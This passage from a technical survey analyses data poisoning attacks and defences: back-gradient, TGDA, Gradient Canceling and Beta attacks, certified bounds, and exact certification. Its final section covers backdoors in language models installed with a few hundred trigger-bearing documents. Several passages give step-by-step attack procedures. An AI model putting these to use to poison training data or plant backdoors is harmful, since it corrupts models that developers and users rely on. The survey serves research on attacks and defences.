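Panda and colleagues therefore define influence through a statistical test. They consider training a model many times with an example and many times without it, and recording the loss on a test example after each run. The more reliably someone can tell from one of these losses whether the run included the training example, the more influential that example is. Training consists of many small random steps, so by a version of the central limit theorem, a single number $\mu$ describes how easy the two cases are to tell apart. This number is the distance between the centres of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the missing example 26% of the time if $\mu = 1$ and 91% of the time if $\mu = 3$. To avoid hundreds of training runs, their method estimates $\mu$ from the gradients at successive steps of a single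 run.

An average effect can hide differences that matter to an attacker. Suppose one poisoned example always lowers a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while another lowers it by one point in one training run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Their average effects are equal. If the attacker has a single victim who trains the model once, only the first example is certain to do some damage. If many organisations train on the same data and the attacker needs only one of them to suffer a large loss, the second is the better choice.

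## What do these attacks assume about the learner and the attacker's knowledge?

An attacker who plans a poisoning attack using their own computer must predict how someone else's model will train, and random seeds are only one of the things that can make the prediction wrong. The table lists what Biggio and colleagues, Mei and Zhu, Li and colleagues, and Koh and Liang each assumed about the learner and the attacker.

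| Assumption | Support vector machine (2012) | General framework (2015) | Recommender (2016) | Influence functions (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single optimum | Yes, training is convex | Yes, training is convex | Only for the nuclear norm | Yes, with damping where it fails |
| Training reaches the optimum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes in the derivation, though one test network had not converged |
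| Smoothness | While no training point changes group | Yes | Yes, with a workaround for the nuclear norm | Yes, with a smoothed hinge |
| Fixed hyperparameters | Yes | Yes, tuned before the attack | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous changes | Pixel values | Any real numbers | Ratings between two limits | Pixel values, though the formula also covers discrete changes |
| Control of labels | Yes | Only in the lake example | Yes, the labels are ratings | No |
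| No cleaning of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes, but one version imitates real users | Yes |
| Attacker's knowledge | Training data and algorithm | Training data, algorithm and settings | All ratings, algorithm and settings | Training data, model and target image |

The smoothness assumption causes the least trouble, because attacks can usually work around it with short steps and a smoothed hinge loss. Learners that clean their data are a large, separate subject. The other assumptions are easier to test one at a time.

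### More than one optimum

A non-convex objective can have a zero gradient at many points, and the implicit function theorem describes how just one of them moves as the data change.

Suppose a model has one parameter and the training objective is $\frac14(\theta^2-1)^2 - s\theta$, where the data determine $s$. When $s = 0$, there are two equally good minima, at $-1$ and $1$. The curvature at each is 2, so implicit differentiation predicts that raising $s$ to 0.1 will move either minimum up by 0.05, which is about right. But a learner that restarts from random parameters may land in the other minimum, about 2 away, which is a much larger change than the shift the attacker planned.

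The formula can also miss a much larger effect. When $s$ passes 0.385, the left-hand minimum disappears, and a learner at that minimum jumps from about $-0.58$ to 1.15. No derivative computed at $s = 0$ predicts this jump. Non-convexity can therefore help or hinder the attacker, who can't use gradient methods to predict which will happen.

### Training that stops early

Implicit differentiation assumes that the learner's gradient $F$ is zero after training. If training stops before the optimum, the formula describes a model that the learner never reaches.

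The toy learner that estimates a mean shows the size of the error. Suppose it uses gradient descent from $\theta = 0$ with step size $\eta$, and its Hessian is $h$. After $T$ steps it has covered a fraction $1-(1-\eta h)^T$ of the distance to the optimum, so a change in the data moves the result by only that fraction of the predicted amount. After 100 steps, the fraction is 99% if $\eta h = 0.05$ but under 10% if $\eta h = 0.001$. A model with many parameters has both steep and flat directions. If it stops training early, the formula overestimates the effect most in the flat directions, which are the ones the dog-and-fish attack exploited.

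Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, dropped the optimality conditions and differentiated the training run itself. Each training step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, F(x_c, \theta_t),$$

where $x_c$ is the attacker's point. The final parameters are thus a long chain of simple functions of $x_c$, and the chain rule gives their derivative. Applying it directly requires every intermediate $\theta_t$. Tang and colleagues later stored these when they unrolled a recommender's training, but a large model takes too much memory for that. Back-gradient optimisation recovers them by running the training backwards:

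1. Train for $T$ steps. Set $q$ to the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the final parameters, and set $G$ to zero.
2. Subtract $\eta\,(\partial F/\partial x_c)^\top q$ from $G$.
3. Subtract $\eta H q$ from $q$, where $H$ is the Hessian at the current parameters.
4. Add $\eta F$ to the parameters, which undoes one training step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all $T$ steps are undone. $G$ is then the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the attacker's point.

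Step 3 needs only a Hessian-vector product. If the curvature stays constant, the result is

$$G = -\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_c}\Big)^{\!\top} \eta\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^k\,\nabla L_{\text{val}},$$

which contains the first $T$ terms of a series for $H^{-1}$. As $T$ grows, the sum approaches the implicit formula. For a short run it gives the smaller response of a learner that stops early.

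Undoing a training step exactly would require the gradient at the earlier parameters, which the algorithm has not yet recovered, so the published version uses the gradient at the later parameters. The error is small when the step size is small. The calculation also retraces one particular training run, so the attacker has to know how the victim trains, including the starting point and step size, which is a more awkward requirement.

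In tests on spam and ransomware detection, Muñoz-González and colleagues used 100 training examples and up to 20 poisoned ones. On the spam data, the error of two linear classifiers rose to about 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. A neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons reached 25%. On the ransomware data, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

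They also attacked logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images. With less than 6% poisoned data, the error nearly doubled. In another version, the attacker wanted 8s to be classified as 3s. With less than 4% poisoned data, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while most other digits were unaffected.

The attack had much less effect on a deep network. A convolutional network with over 450,000 parameters learned to tell 1s, 5s and 6s apart from 1,000 images, and ten poisoned images raised its error only slightly, and not significantly. The same number of poisoned images raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Ten images is few, and the experiment was presented as a proof of concept, but it did show that a usable gradient was not enough to make the attack effective.

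### Networks trained to completion

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used the complete MNIST and CIFAR-10 data sets instead of small samples. The attacker added 3% poison, and the victim then trained from scratch as it would on clean data. They compared earlier attacks with a new one, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). It again uses the implicit formula, but trains a second neural network to turn ordinary images into poisoned ones, so it can produce the whole batch at once. The attacking network takes one step for every 20 steps of the victim's training, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

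The last three columns of the table give the loss of accuracy in percentage points. For MNIST, the earlier attack is back-gradient optimisation, and for CIFAR-10 it is MetaPoison, which was designed for targeted attacks.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Flipped labels | Earlier attack | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
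| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

Back-gradient optimisation, which creates its points one by one, took 2,153 hours (about three months) on the MNIST convolutional network and lowered the victim's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. TGDA took 75 hours. Lu and colleagues conclude that neural networks are generally more robust than logistic regression to this kind of attack. That is true on MNIST when measured in percentage points, but the networks also had fewer errors to begin with. TGDA raised the error of logistic regression by about a third, from 7.65% to 10.44%, and more than doubled that of the MNIST convolutional network, from 0.87% to 1.98%. The error of ResNet-18 also doubled.

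They also varied the size of the training set for a classifier of 1s and 7s while keeping the poison at 3%. Both the 2012 attack and back-gradient optimisation became less effective as the set grew. Dilution alone doesn't explain this, since the number of poisoned points grew in proportion. The result confirms the suspicion that experiments with 100 images overstate the danger to a classifier trained on thousands.

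When poisoning attacks do little harm, it is unclear whether they are poorly designed or no effective attack exists. An attacker could do far more harm by overwriting a network's parameters directly than by poisoning its training data. In one comparison, a direct change of 50% in the parameters' overall size cut the accuracy of the MNIST convolutional network to 73%, whereas TGDA's poison moved the parameters by 74% and left the accuracy at 98%. Much worse models therefore exist close to the good one, but it was still unknown whether 3% poison could lead a learner to them.

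Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when it can. A learner can stop at a target model $w$ only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples cancel there. For two-class logistic regression, let $t = y\,w^\top x$ be an example's score under the target model, which is positive if the model classifies the example correctly. The part of that example's gradient that lies along $w$ is

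$$w^\top \nabla_w \ell = -\frac{t}{1+e^t},$$

which can never fall below about $-0.28$, wherever the attacker puts the point. If the average over the clean data is $c > 0$, the attacker needs at least $c/0.28$ poisoned points for every clean one. With unrestricted features, that number is also sufficient. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because one extreme point can cancel any gradient.

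The threshold depends heavily on which bad model the attacker aims for, and it is far lower if that model makes its errors with little confidence. If the target misclassifies half of the clean examples, with scores of $-2$ on those and 2 on the rest, then $c$ is about 0.76 and the attacker needs 2.7 poisoned points per clean one. Dividing all the weights by ten changes no prediction, but it shrinks the scores to $\pm 0.2$ and $c$ to about 0.01, so fewer than four poisoned points per hundred clean ones are enough.

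The 2023 paper's attack, Gradient Canceling, picks a target model and then searches for poisoned data whose gradient cancels that of the clean data at that model. With well-chosen targets, it did significantly more damage than earlier methods on a range of models, including residual networks. So the weakness in 2022 came partly from the attacks and partly from the budget. For a neural network, however, a zero gradient at the target is necessary but not sufficient for training to end there, and a victim who starts from random parameters may end up with a different model.

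Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, pointed out that researchers had tested targeted attacks with identical goals under different and often unrealistic conditions. They found that the attacks were highly sensitive to details of the test and that some did not carry over to realistic settings, so they built standard benchmarks for comparing attacks. Their warning still applies to newer attacks such as *Infusion*, whose effect faded with longer training.

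### Hyperparameters that the learner retunes

Mei and Zhu chose the regularisation of their wine classifier by cross-validation, on clean data, and then kept it fixed while the attacker altered the wines. A real learner would probably tune it again on the data it received. The parameters then respond to the poison in two ways:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dD} = \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D} + \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\lambda}\,\frac{d\lambda}{dD}.$$

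The attacks include only the first term. Muñoz-González and colleagues mention that the inner problem could also cover hyperparameters, but leave them fixed too.

An attack's effect can depend on whether the learner retunes its regularisation strength $\lambda$ after the data is poisoned. In a small example, ten points have $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and the learner fits $y = \theta x$ by ridge regression, so $\hat\theta = \sum xy/(\sum x^2 + \lambda)$. On clean data $\lambda = 0$ is best and $\hat\theta = 1$. An attacker who adds the point $(2, 12)$ raises $\hat\theta$ to $34/14$, or 2.43, but if the learner retunes $\lambda$ on clean validation data, it picks $\lambda = 20$, which brings $\hat\theta$ back to 1. An attacker who adds $(2, -3)$ instead lowers $\hat\theta$ to 0.29, and no positive $\lambda$ can help, because regularisation only shrinks the parameter further towards zero.

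Retuning thus protects against poison that inflates the weights, and an attacker who expects it should try to shrink the weights or change their direction instead. The protection also depends on clean validation data, because if the learner cross-validates on the poisoned set, the poison affects the choice of $\lambda$ too. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks with the Right Hyperparameters*, by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, studies learners that retune after an attack, and its title is consistent with the first half of this example.

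If the learner tunes $\lambda$ to minimise the same loss that the attacker wants to raise, a slight change in $\lambda$ has almost no effect on that loss. The attacker's usual gradient therefore remains correct for a small step, provided the attacker retunes the surrogate as well as retraining it. Ignoring retuning becomes a serious mistake when the changes add up.

### Labels and whole numbers

Whether an attacker can control labels depends on the service. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, let users confirm or dispute its verdicts, so a patient attacker could submit false labels. Where trusted people do the labelling, the attacker has to leave the labels correct. The dog-and-fish attack and TGDA show that poisoning is still possible under this constraint.

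Discrete features cause a different problem. An email either contains a word or doesn't, but a gradient step may set that word's feature to 0.3. Rounding this to zero undoes the step, and rounding it to one makes the change far too large for the gradient to be reliable. The attacker then has to search through the possible replacements instead of following the gradient.

### Attacks planned on a surrogate

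An attacker who can't see the victim's model has to plan on a substitute. Let $g_v$ be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the poisoned features and $g_s$ the gradient that the attacker computes on the surrogate. If the attacker moves the poison a short distance $r$ in the direction of $g_s$, the victim's loss rises by approximately

$$r\,\|g_v\|\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The attack keeps half of its effect at 60 degrees and loses all of it at 90. A victim with small gradients is hard to hurt even if the surrogate is perfect.

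Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, another linear classifier called Adaline, and the small neural network. Poison designed for one linear model did almost as much damage to the other, and had a smaller but still noticeable effect on the neural network. Poison designed for the network did much less harm to the linear models. On the digits, images designed for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and those designed for the convolutional network harmed logistic regression no more than random label flips did.

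In all of these tests the attacker still had the victim's exact training data, and only the algorithm was hidden. The reverse case, a known algorithm and hidden data, looks easier for the attacker. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues poisoned LASSO about as well with a surrogate data set from the same source as with the real one. This makes sense for a simple model, since two samples from the same distribution produce similar parameters and therefore similar gradients. In the MovieLens comparison of 2026, the gains were usually small when the recommender's architecture differed from the surrogate's.

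### Poisoning without the inner problem

Cinà and colleagues argued in 2021 that an attacker who faces a linear classifier need not solve a bilevel problem at all. Their "Beta" attack has no learner in it. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, describe how it works:

1. Pick $k$ random examples from the class under attack. These are the prototypes $x_1, \dots, x_k$.
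2. Form a candidate $x_p = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ with random coefficients between 0 and 1, and clip its features to the allowed range.
3. Estimate how densely the attacked class is packed around $x_p$, by placing a small Gaussian bump on each known example and adding up the bumps.
4. Adjust the coefficients $\beta_i$ by gradient ascent to raise this density, and repeat until it hardly changes.
5. Add $x_p$ to the training set with the other class's label.

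The poison therefore sits where the attacked class is most typical, with the wrong label. No straight boundary can separate those points from their neighbours, so the data stop being linearly separable and a linear classifier must misclassify some points. A flexible model could fit a small region around the poison without changing how it classifies the rest of the class. This fits the earlier studies that Gulciftci and Gursoy report, in which the attack was highly effective against linear models in particular and took far less computation than a bilevel attack.

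Most of the table's assumptions are no longer needed. The attacker needs some examples from the same source, features that he can blend, and control of the label. The algorithm must be roughly linear, but he doesn't need to know its name or hyperparameters, and it doesn't need a unique optimum or a finished training run. In a case like the 2012 attack, where the attacker controls the label and the classifier is linear, much of the work of differentiating through the learner may have been unnecessary.

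The shortcut also makes the poison easy to detect. The attack moves every point towards the same dense region, so the poisoned points end up close together, near the middle of the wrong class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Gulciftci and Gursoy detected all of them with no false positives by flagging examples that were unusually close to their neighbours. They designed this test for the Beta attack, and an attacker who knew about it could spread the points out, though this would presumably make the attack less effective.

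### Does the attacker know too much?

Researchers usually defend the assumption of an all-knowing attacker by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, as Li and colleagues did for recommenders. They argued that an attacker can often learn the algorithm and even its settings, for instance from an insider, and that a defender who relies on secrecy will underestimate the threat. Mei and Zhu more modestly called full knowledge of the algorithm a strong assumption that serves as a starting point.

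Kerckhoffs's principle is sound, but full-knowledge attacks assume more than it requires. In cryptography, the principle allows everything to be public except the key. Full-knowledge attacks assume that the attacker knows everything, including other people's training data, so the learner has no secret equivalent to a key. A learner could keep one, such as a private validation set, and still follow the principle.

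The damage done by a gradient-based attack with perfect knowledge is only a lower bound on the worst case, because the method may miss the worst attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues, however, say that perfect-knowledge attacks show the upper bounds on the damage a system may suffer. Back-gradient optimisation lowered the accuracy of the MNIST convolutional network by 0.09 percentage points, while TGDA lowered it by 1.11 points with the same knowledge and budget. A defender who took the first figure as the worst case would have underestimated the possible damage by a factor of twelve.

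Kerckhoffs' principle also covers only what the attacker knows. It doesn't justify assuming that the learner accepts any label it receives, trains on only a hundred examples or never retunes. Checking labels, using more data and retuning don't depend on secrecy, so an analysis that leaves them out can exaggerate the danger even when the attacker knows everything.

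## How much damage can a given number of poisoned points do?

Gradient attacks give only a lower bound on the possible damage, because they may stop at a local optimum. A defender needs a certificate, which is a proof of an upper bound that holds for every attack within a budget.

An attacker who chooses poisoned points greedily, one at a time, can do less damage than the best attack with the same number of points. One example involves a learned index, a database index in which a linear regression predicts each key's position in the sorted list. Inserting keys that spoil the fit makes searches slower. Take the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, an example from Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*. By their formulas, the regression's mean squared error is 0.13. Inserting 12, the best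 single key, raises the error to 0.30. A greedy attacker keeps 12 and adds the best second key, 10, which raises the error to 0.56. The best pair, 37 and 38, raises it to 0.60.

For this learner, Sato and colleagues could measure how far the greedy attack falls short of the optimum. They proved that the best single key always lies next to a legitimate one. In the best attack with several keys, each inserted key is next to a legitimate key or connected to one by a run of other inserted keys. This leaves few enough candidates to find the optimum in small cases. Across 3,000 such cases, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93.3% of the optimal error, and an upper bound that is quick to compute was never more than 9.2% above the optimum. But this regression has only two parameters and one feature. For most learners, the lower and upper bounds are much further apart.

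### A bound that covers every attack

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives an upper bound on the damage for classifiers with convex losses. The learner first discards outliers, defined as points outside a permitted region $\mathcal F$, such as a ball around the centre of each class. It then minimises the loss on the remaining points, limiting the size of the parameters instead of penalising it.

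Suppose the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ points to $n$ clean ones. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss on the clean points and $P(\theta)$ the average loss on the poisoned points, all of which lie in $\mathcal F$. The argument has three steps:

1. Losses are never negative, so the clean loss $L(\hat\theta)$ of the learned model is at most $L(\hat\theta) + \epsilon P(\hat\theta)$.
2. Training minimises this sum, so no other permitted $\theta$ gives a smaller value.
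3. For any $\theta$, the average $P(\theta)$ is at most the highest loss that a single point in $\mathcal F$ can have.

Together these give

$$L(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta \Big[\, L(\theta) + \epsilon \max_{z \in \mathcal F} \ell(z, \theta) \Big].$$

The bound does not depend on the attacker's choice of data, so it covers every attack within the budget. The right-hand side is a minimax problem, in which the learner minimises the loss and the attacker maximises it. It is convex in $\theta$, so gradient descent can solve it. Each step finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model and adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. The points found along the way form a candidate attack, which gives a lower bound to compare with the upper one. Steinhardt and colleagues found that the two often nearly matched.

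The bound can exceed the actual damage because it counts the loss on the poisoned points as damage. Suppose a learner estimates the mean of some numbers by least squares. The clean numbers have a mean of 0, the permitted region runs from −1 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is 3%. The bound allows the clean loss to rise by 0.03. The worst attack puts every poisoned point at 1, which moves the mean to 0.029 and raises the clean loss by only 0.0008.

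In their experiments, two image data sets resisted attack even when the only defence was a simple outlier filter. One contained handwritten 1s and 7s, and the other contained the dog and fish photographs that Koh and Liang had used. A model classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative was much more vulnerable. Adding 3% poisoned data raised its test error from 12% to 23%.

As Costa and colleagues point out, the certificate bounds the test loss only if the training and test losses are close and the filter keeps all the clean points. The permitted region must also be fixed in advance, because the attacker can move it if the learner estimates the class centres from poisoned data.

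### Why some data sets resist

Part of the explanation comes from counting how many points an attacker needs to reach a particular bad model. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) derived such a count in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to end up with the model $\theta^*$. The total loss over the clean and poisoned data must then be no higher at $\theta^*$ than at any other $\theta$. If $\theta^*$ has a higher loss on the clean data, the poisoned points have to make up the difference. Leaving out the regulariser, the attacker needs at least

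$$m \;\ge\; \frac{n\,\big(L(\theta^*) - L(\theta)\big)}{\max_{z\in\mathcal F}\big(\ell(z,\theta) - \ell(z,\theta^*)\big)}$$

points, for every $\theta$ that makes the denominator positive. Their attack repeatedly trains a model on the data so far and adds the point whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under $\theta^*$ by the most. They proved that the learned model converges to the target if the target is attainable. The attacker still has to choose the target, so the method doesn't find the most damaging attack for a fixed budget.

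A one-dimensional classifier shows what the count depends on. The score is $wx$, the loss is the hinge loss, and every clean point lies at a distance $s$ from zero on the correct side. The attacker wants to push $w$ down to zero, where the model is useless and each clean point has a loss of 1. The model $w = 1/s$ has no loss on the clean data. If permitted points can lie up to a distance $B$ from zero, a mislabelled point at that distance has a loss of $1 + B/s$ under the good model and 1 under the useless one. The formula then gives

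$$m \ge \frac{n}{B/s} = n\,\frac{s}{B},$$

and this number is also sufficient, because the pull of the poisoned points then balances that of the clean ones. If the permitted region extends no farther than the clean data, the attacker needs as many points as the learner has. If it extends 33 times as far, 3% is enough.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for Gaussian data in *What Distributions Are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They proved that a linear learner can resist poisoning without a defence if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the region of permitted poison is small. These properties largely explained why the best known attacks did far more damage on some benchmark data sets than on others. The same properties probably help to explain the IMDB result. Real reviews mix positive and negative words,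 so an artificial review made only of strongly positive words can lie much farther from the boundary than real ones.

### Searching for the worst attack

Exact methods try to close the gap between the two bounds with a general technique called *branch and bound*. A solver divides the possible attacks into groups and computes an upper bound on the damage in each group from a simplified version of the problem. It discards any group whose bound is below the damage of the best attack found so far, and divides the rest further. If no groups remain, the best attack found is provably the worst case. If time runs out first, the highest remaining bound is still a certified upper limit on the damage any attack can do.

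Costa and colleagues applied this in November 2026 to logistic regression with added points. The KKT conditions turn the bilevel problem into a single one, but they contain the function $\sigma$, which is hard to bound well. For any score $t$ and any number $a$ between 0 and 1, the quantity

$$\log(1+e^t) + a\log a + (1-a)\log(1-a) - at$$

is never negative, and it is zero only when $a = \sigma(t)$. It is therefore enough to require that the sum of these quantities over all examples be at most zero, which forces each of them to be zero. With the help of the KKT conditions, this requirement becomes a single convex inequality. The only non-convex parts left are products of pairs of variables that belong to the poisoned points, and solvers have standard ways to bound such products.

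They tested the method on eight data sets with between 64 and about 1,380 training points. The attacker added 5% to 20% more points, split evenly between the classes, and kept every feature within the range of the clean data. The table gives results for four of the data sets with 5% poison. The losses are totals over the clean training data for one split. The drop in accuracy is an average over five splits, using attacks found by a local solver.

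| Data set | Accuracy lost (points) | Loss under best attack found | Upper bound, new method | Simple upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1.4 | 45.6 | 73.8 | 149.0 |
| Banknote | 13.2 | 210.0 | 248.6 | 300.1 |
| College | 14.4 | 102.5 | 126.1 | 170.5 |
| Spambase | 26.0 | 913.0 | 967.4 | 1,004.4 |

The simple bound needs no solver. It uses the same argument as Steinhardt and colleagues, but compares the learned model only with one whose weights are all zero, which gives every example a probability of one half. Applying the solver directly to the KKT conditions never improved on this bound within an hour, but the new method did in all 32 combinations of data set and budget. The new method's bounds were still 4.2% to 78.3% above the best attack found, and none of the 128 one-hour runs of the four methods proved that an attack was optimal. Strictly speaking, the new bounds hold only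 for a slightly restricted problem, because the solver could not handle values of $a$ very close to 0 or 1.

On Spambase, the gap is small because the attack leaves little further damage to do. With only 69 added points, it raises the loss per clean email to 0.66, close to the 0.69 of a model that guesses. In most emails, nearly all word frequencies are close to zero, so a point with many features at their maximum lies far from the genuine data. Costa and colleagues suggest such combinations as one possible reason for the differences between data sets, but they did not test this.

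Work on regression has mostly produced stronger attacks rather than certificates. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* attacks the elastic net, a linear regression that penalises both the absolute and the squared weights. With 100 training points and 50 features, the attack raised the validation error from 8.48 to about 17, compared with 11.3 for the best of 2,000 random perturbations. The paper describes the allowed change as 3% of the size of the responses, but this refers to squared size, and the unsquared figure is about 17%. The algorithm stops where small changes no longer help the attacker, so its result is again a lower bound on the possible damage.

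In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues (2025) looked for a global optimum. According to Costa and colleagues, Guedes-Ayala's group could solve only toy examples exactly and used a heuristic for the rest.

### Certifying the training run

The methods above assume that training reaches the optimum. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, instead include the training run in the optimisation problem, which has variables for each altered example, the parameters after every gradient step and the final predictions. Binary variables record whether the attacker altered an example and which of the hinge loss's two linear pieces applies to it. Any solution is a working attack, and any upper bound from the solver is a certificate.

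The guarantee applies to one random seed, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed. The formulation also covers neural networks, but the experiments used only linear models with 80 to 320 training points. On 100 artificial points arranged in two interlocking crescents, the solver could prove within an hour which label flips were worst only when the attacker flipped five or fewer. There are 1.2 billion ways to choose six labels out of 100. For larger budgets, the solver still produced valid certificates.

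The difficulty of finding the worst attack depends on the loss function as well as the number of altered points. Squared error has no kink, so a problem that uses it needs fewer binary variables than one with the hinge loss. For a linear regression with squared error on 320 diabetes patients, the solver found the worst way to alter up to 50 recorded responses by at most 0.5 each. The attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

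Older certification methods bound the possible parameters after each training step and pass these bounds on to the next step. They scale to larger models, but in all of these experiments they could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small data sets.

The damage to a neural network can also be bounded without following its training run. As a network's layers become very wide, training it increasingly resembles training a kernel method with a fixed kernel, the *neural tangent kernel*. With a suitable loss and regulariser, the limit is a support vector machine. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) replaced training with the support vector machine's optimality conditions and used yes-or-no variables to record which group each training point belongs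 to. Altering features also changes the kernel, so they allowed each kernel value to vary within a range. This keeps the certificate valid but may overstate the damage.

When the attacker can change only labels, the kernel stays fixed. The unknown labels are then multiplied by the dual weights, and linear inequalities can express these products exactly because each label is either 1 or −1. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2025) used these inequalities to obtain exact certificates in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. Many of the networks in both papers classify the nodes of a graph, such as articles linked by citations. As Sosnin and colleagues point out, the certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, so they are approximations for real ones.

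### Changing a single prediction

An attacker may need to change only one prediction, such as the automatic rejection of their own loan application. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how many training labels the attacker must flip to do this. They assume only that the victim uses some linear classifier, and define robustness as the smallest number of flips after which a single linear classifier can fit every training label and give the target the attacker's label. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. Flipping labels to change one prediction is easy for a support vector machine with a very small $C$, but that special case fixes the learner and all its dual weights.

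The minimum number of label flips an attacker needs is too hard to compute exactly for large data sets, but it can be bounded. The upper bound is the number of original training labels that a classifier gets wrong after training on the data set plus many copies of the target with the attacker's label. The lower bound comes from splitting the training set into small parts, finding the minimum for each part exactly, and adding up the results. The sum is a lower bound because no classifier can need fewer flips on a part than that part's own minimum.

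On 15 data sets with 1,335 to 80,136 training points, the average upper bound on the number of label flips needed to change a prediction ranged from about 1% of the labels to about 32%. For one handwritten 0, flipping two of some 1,400 labels was enough to make a linear classifier label it a 4. The average lower bound was below one label on 11 of the data sets, so it usually guaranteed almost no robustness. It was more useful for some individual predictions, such as the 5% of census test points with lower bounds above 500 labels.

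Neither bound says much about a particular learner. The definition requires the classifier to fit every label after the attack, whereas most learners accept some training errors. On noisy data, even the best linear classifier gets many labels wrong, and the definition counts all of these as flips although the attacker could leave them alone. A real learner may therefore change its prediction after fewer flips than the "lower bound". On a text data set called Emo, with features from the language model BERT, the average lower bound was 560 labels. An older method based on influence functions, which knows the learner, found sets averaging 232 labels for 77% of the test points. (The comparison is rough, because the two averages cover different test points.)

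The upper bound shows that a classifier giving the target the attacker's label exists, but the learner may choose another. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the selected labels in the digit data and retrained, the target received the attacker's label only 17% of the time.

### Fraction or count?

Koh and Liang expected their attack on a dog-and-fish classifier to become harder with more training data. The bounds above imply the same for attacks on overall accuracy, because Steinhardt's bound depends on the fraction $\epsilon$ and, in Suya's formula, the number of points needed grows in proportion to the clean data. By this reasoning, someone who can write only a few hundred documents should be unable to affect a language model trained on billions.

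Experiments with *backdoors* contradict this. A backdoor makes a model behave as the attacker wants only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested several attacks on language models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). According to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the poison made up 0.1% of the data for each attack, but one backdoor survived later training even at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, which makes the model's output useless when the trigger appears.

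In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using over 20 times as much clean data for the largest models as for the smallest. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size. For the largest model, these documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training tokens.

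Halder, Dey and Pehlevan's *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (September 2026) helps to reconcile these results with the bounds. It examines how a model's performance on clean text declines as the poisoned fraction $\epsilon$ grows. For a smooth learner with a well-defined optimum, the parameters move in proportion to $\epsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. But when Halder and colleagues trained language models on randomly poisoned text, the damage followed a power law whose exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

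One analysis uses a regression in which each example informs the learner about a single feature. Some examples are very large, so the learner limits the influence of each example with a cut-off $\tau$. Raising the cut-off preserves more of the information in rare, large examples but lets each poisoned example do more harm. The result depends on the number of clean examples for each feature.

- *Scarce data.* Each feature has only a few clean examples, so one poisoned example can dominate it. A small fraction of the features, proportional to $\epsilon$, have errors of size $\tau$, and the squared error from poisoning is proportional to $\epsilon\tau^2$.
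- *Ample data.* Every feature has many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison shifts each feature by about $\epsilon\tau$, so the squared error is proportional to $(\epsilon\tau)^2$.

If the chance that an example's size exceeds $u$ falls as $u^{-q}$, the best cut-off gives damage proportional to $\epsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ when data are scarce and $\epsilon^{2-2/q}$ when they are ample. With $q = 2$, the exponents are ½ and 1, so reducing the poisoned fraction a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold when data are scarce and a hundredfold when they are ample, compared with ten-thousandfold for the smooth learner.

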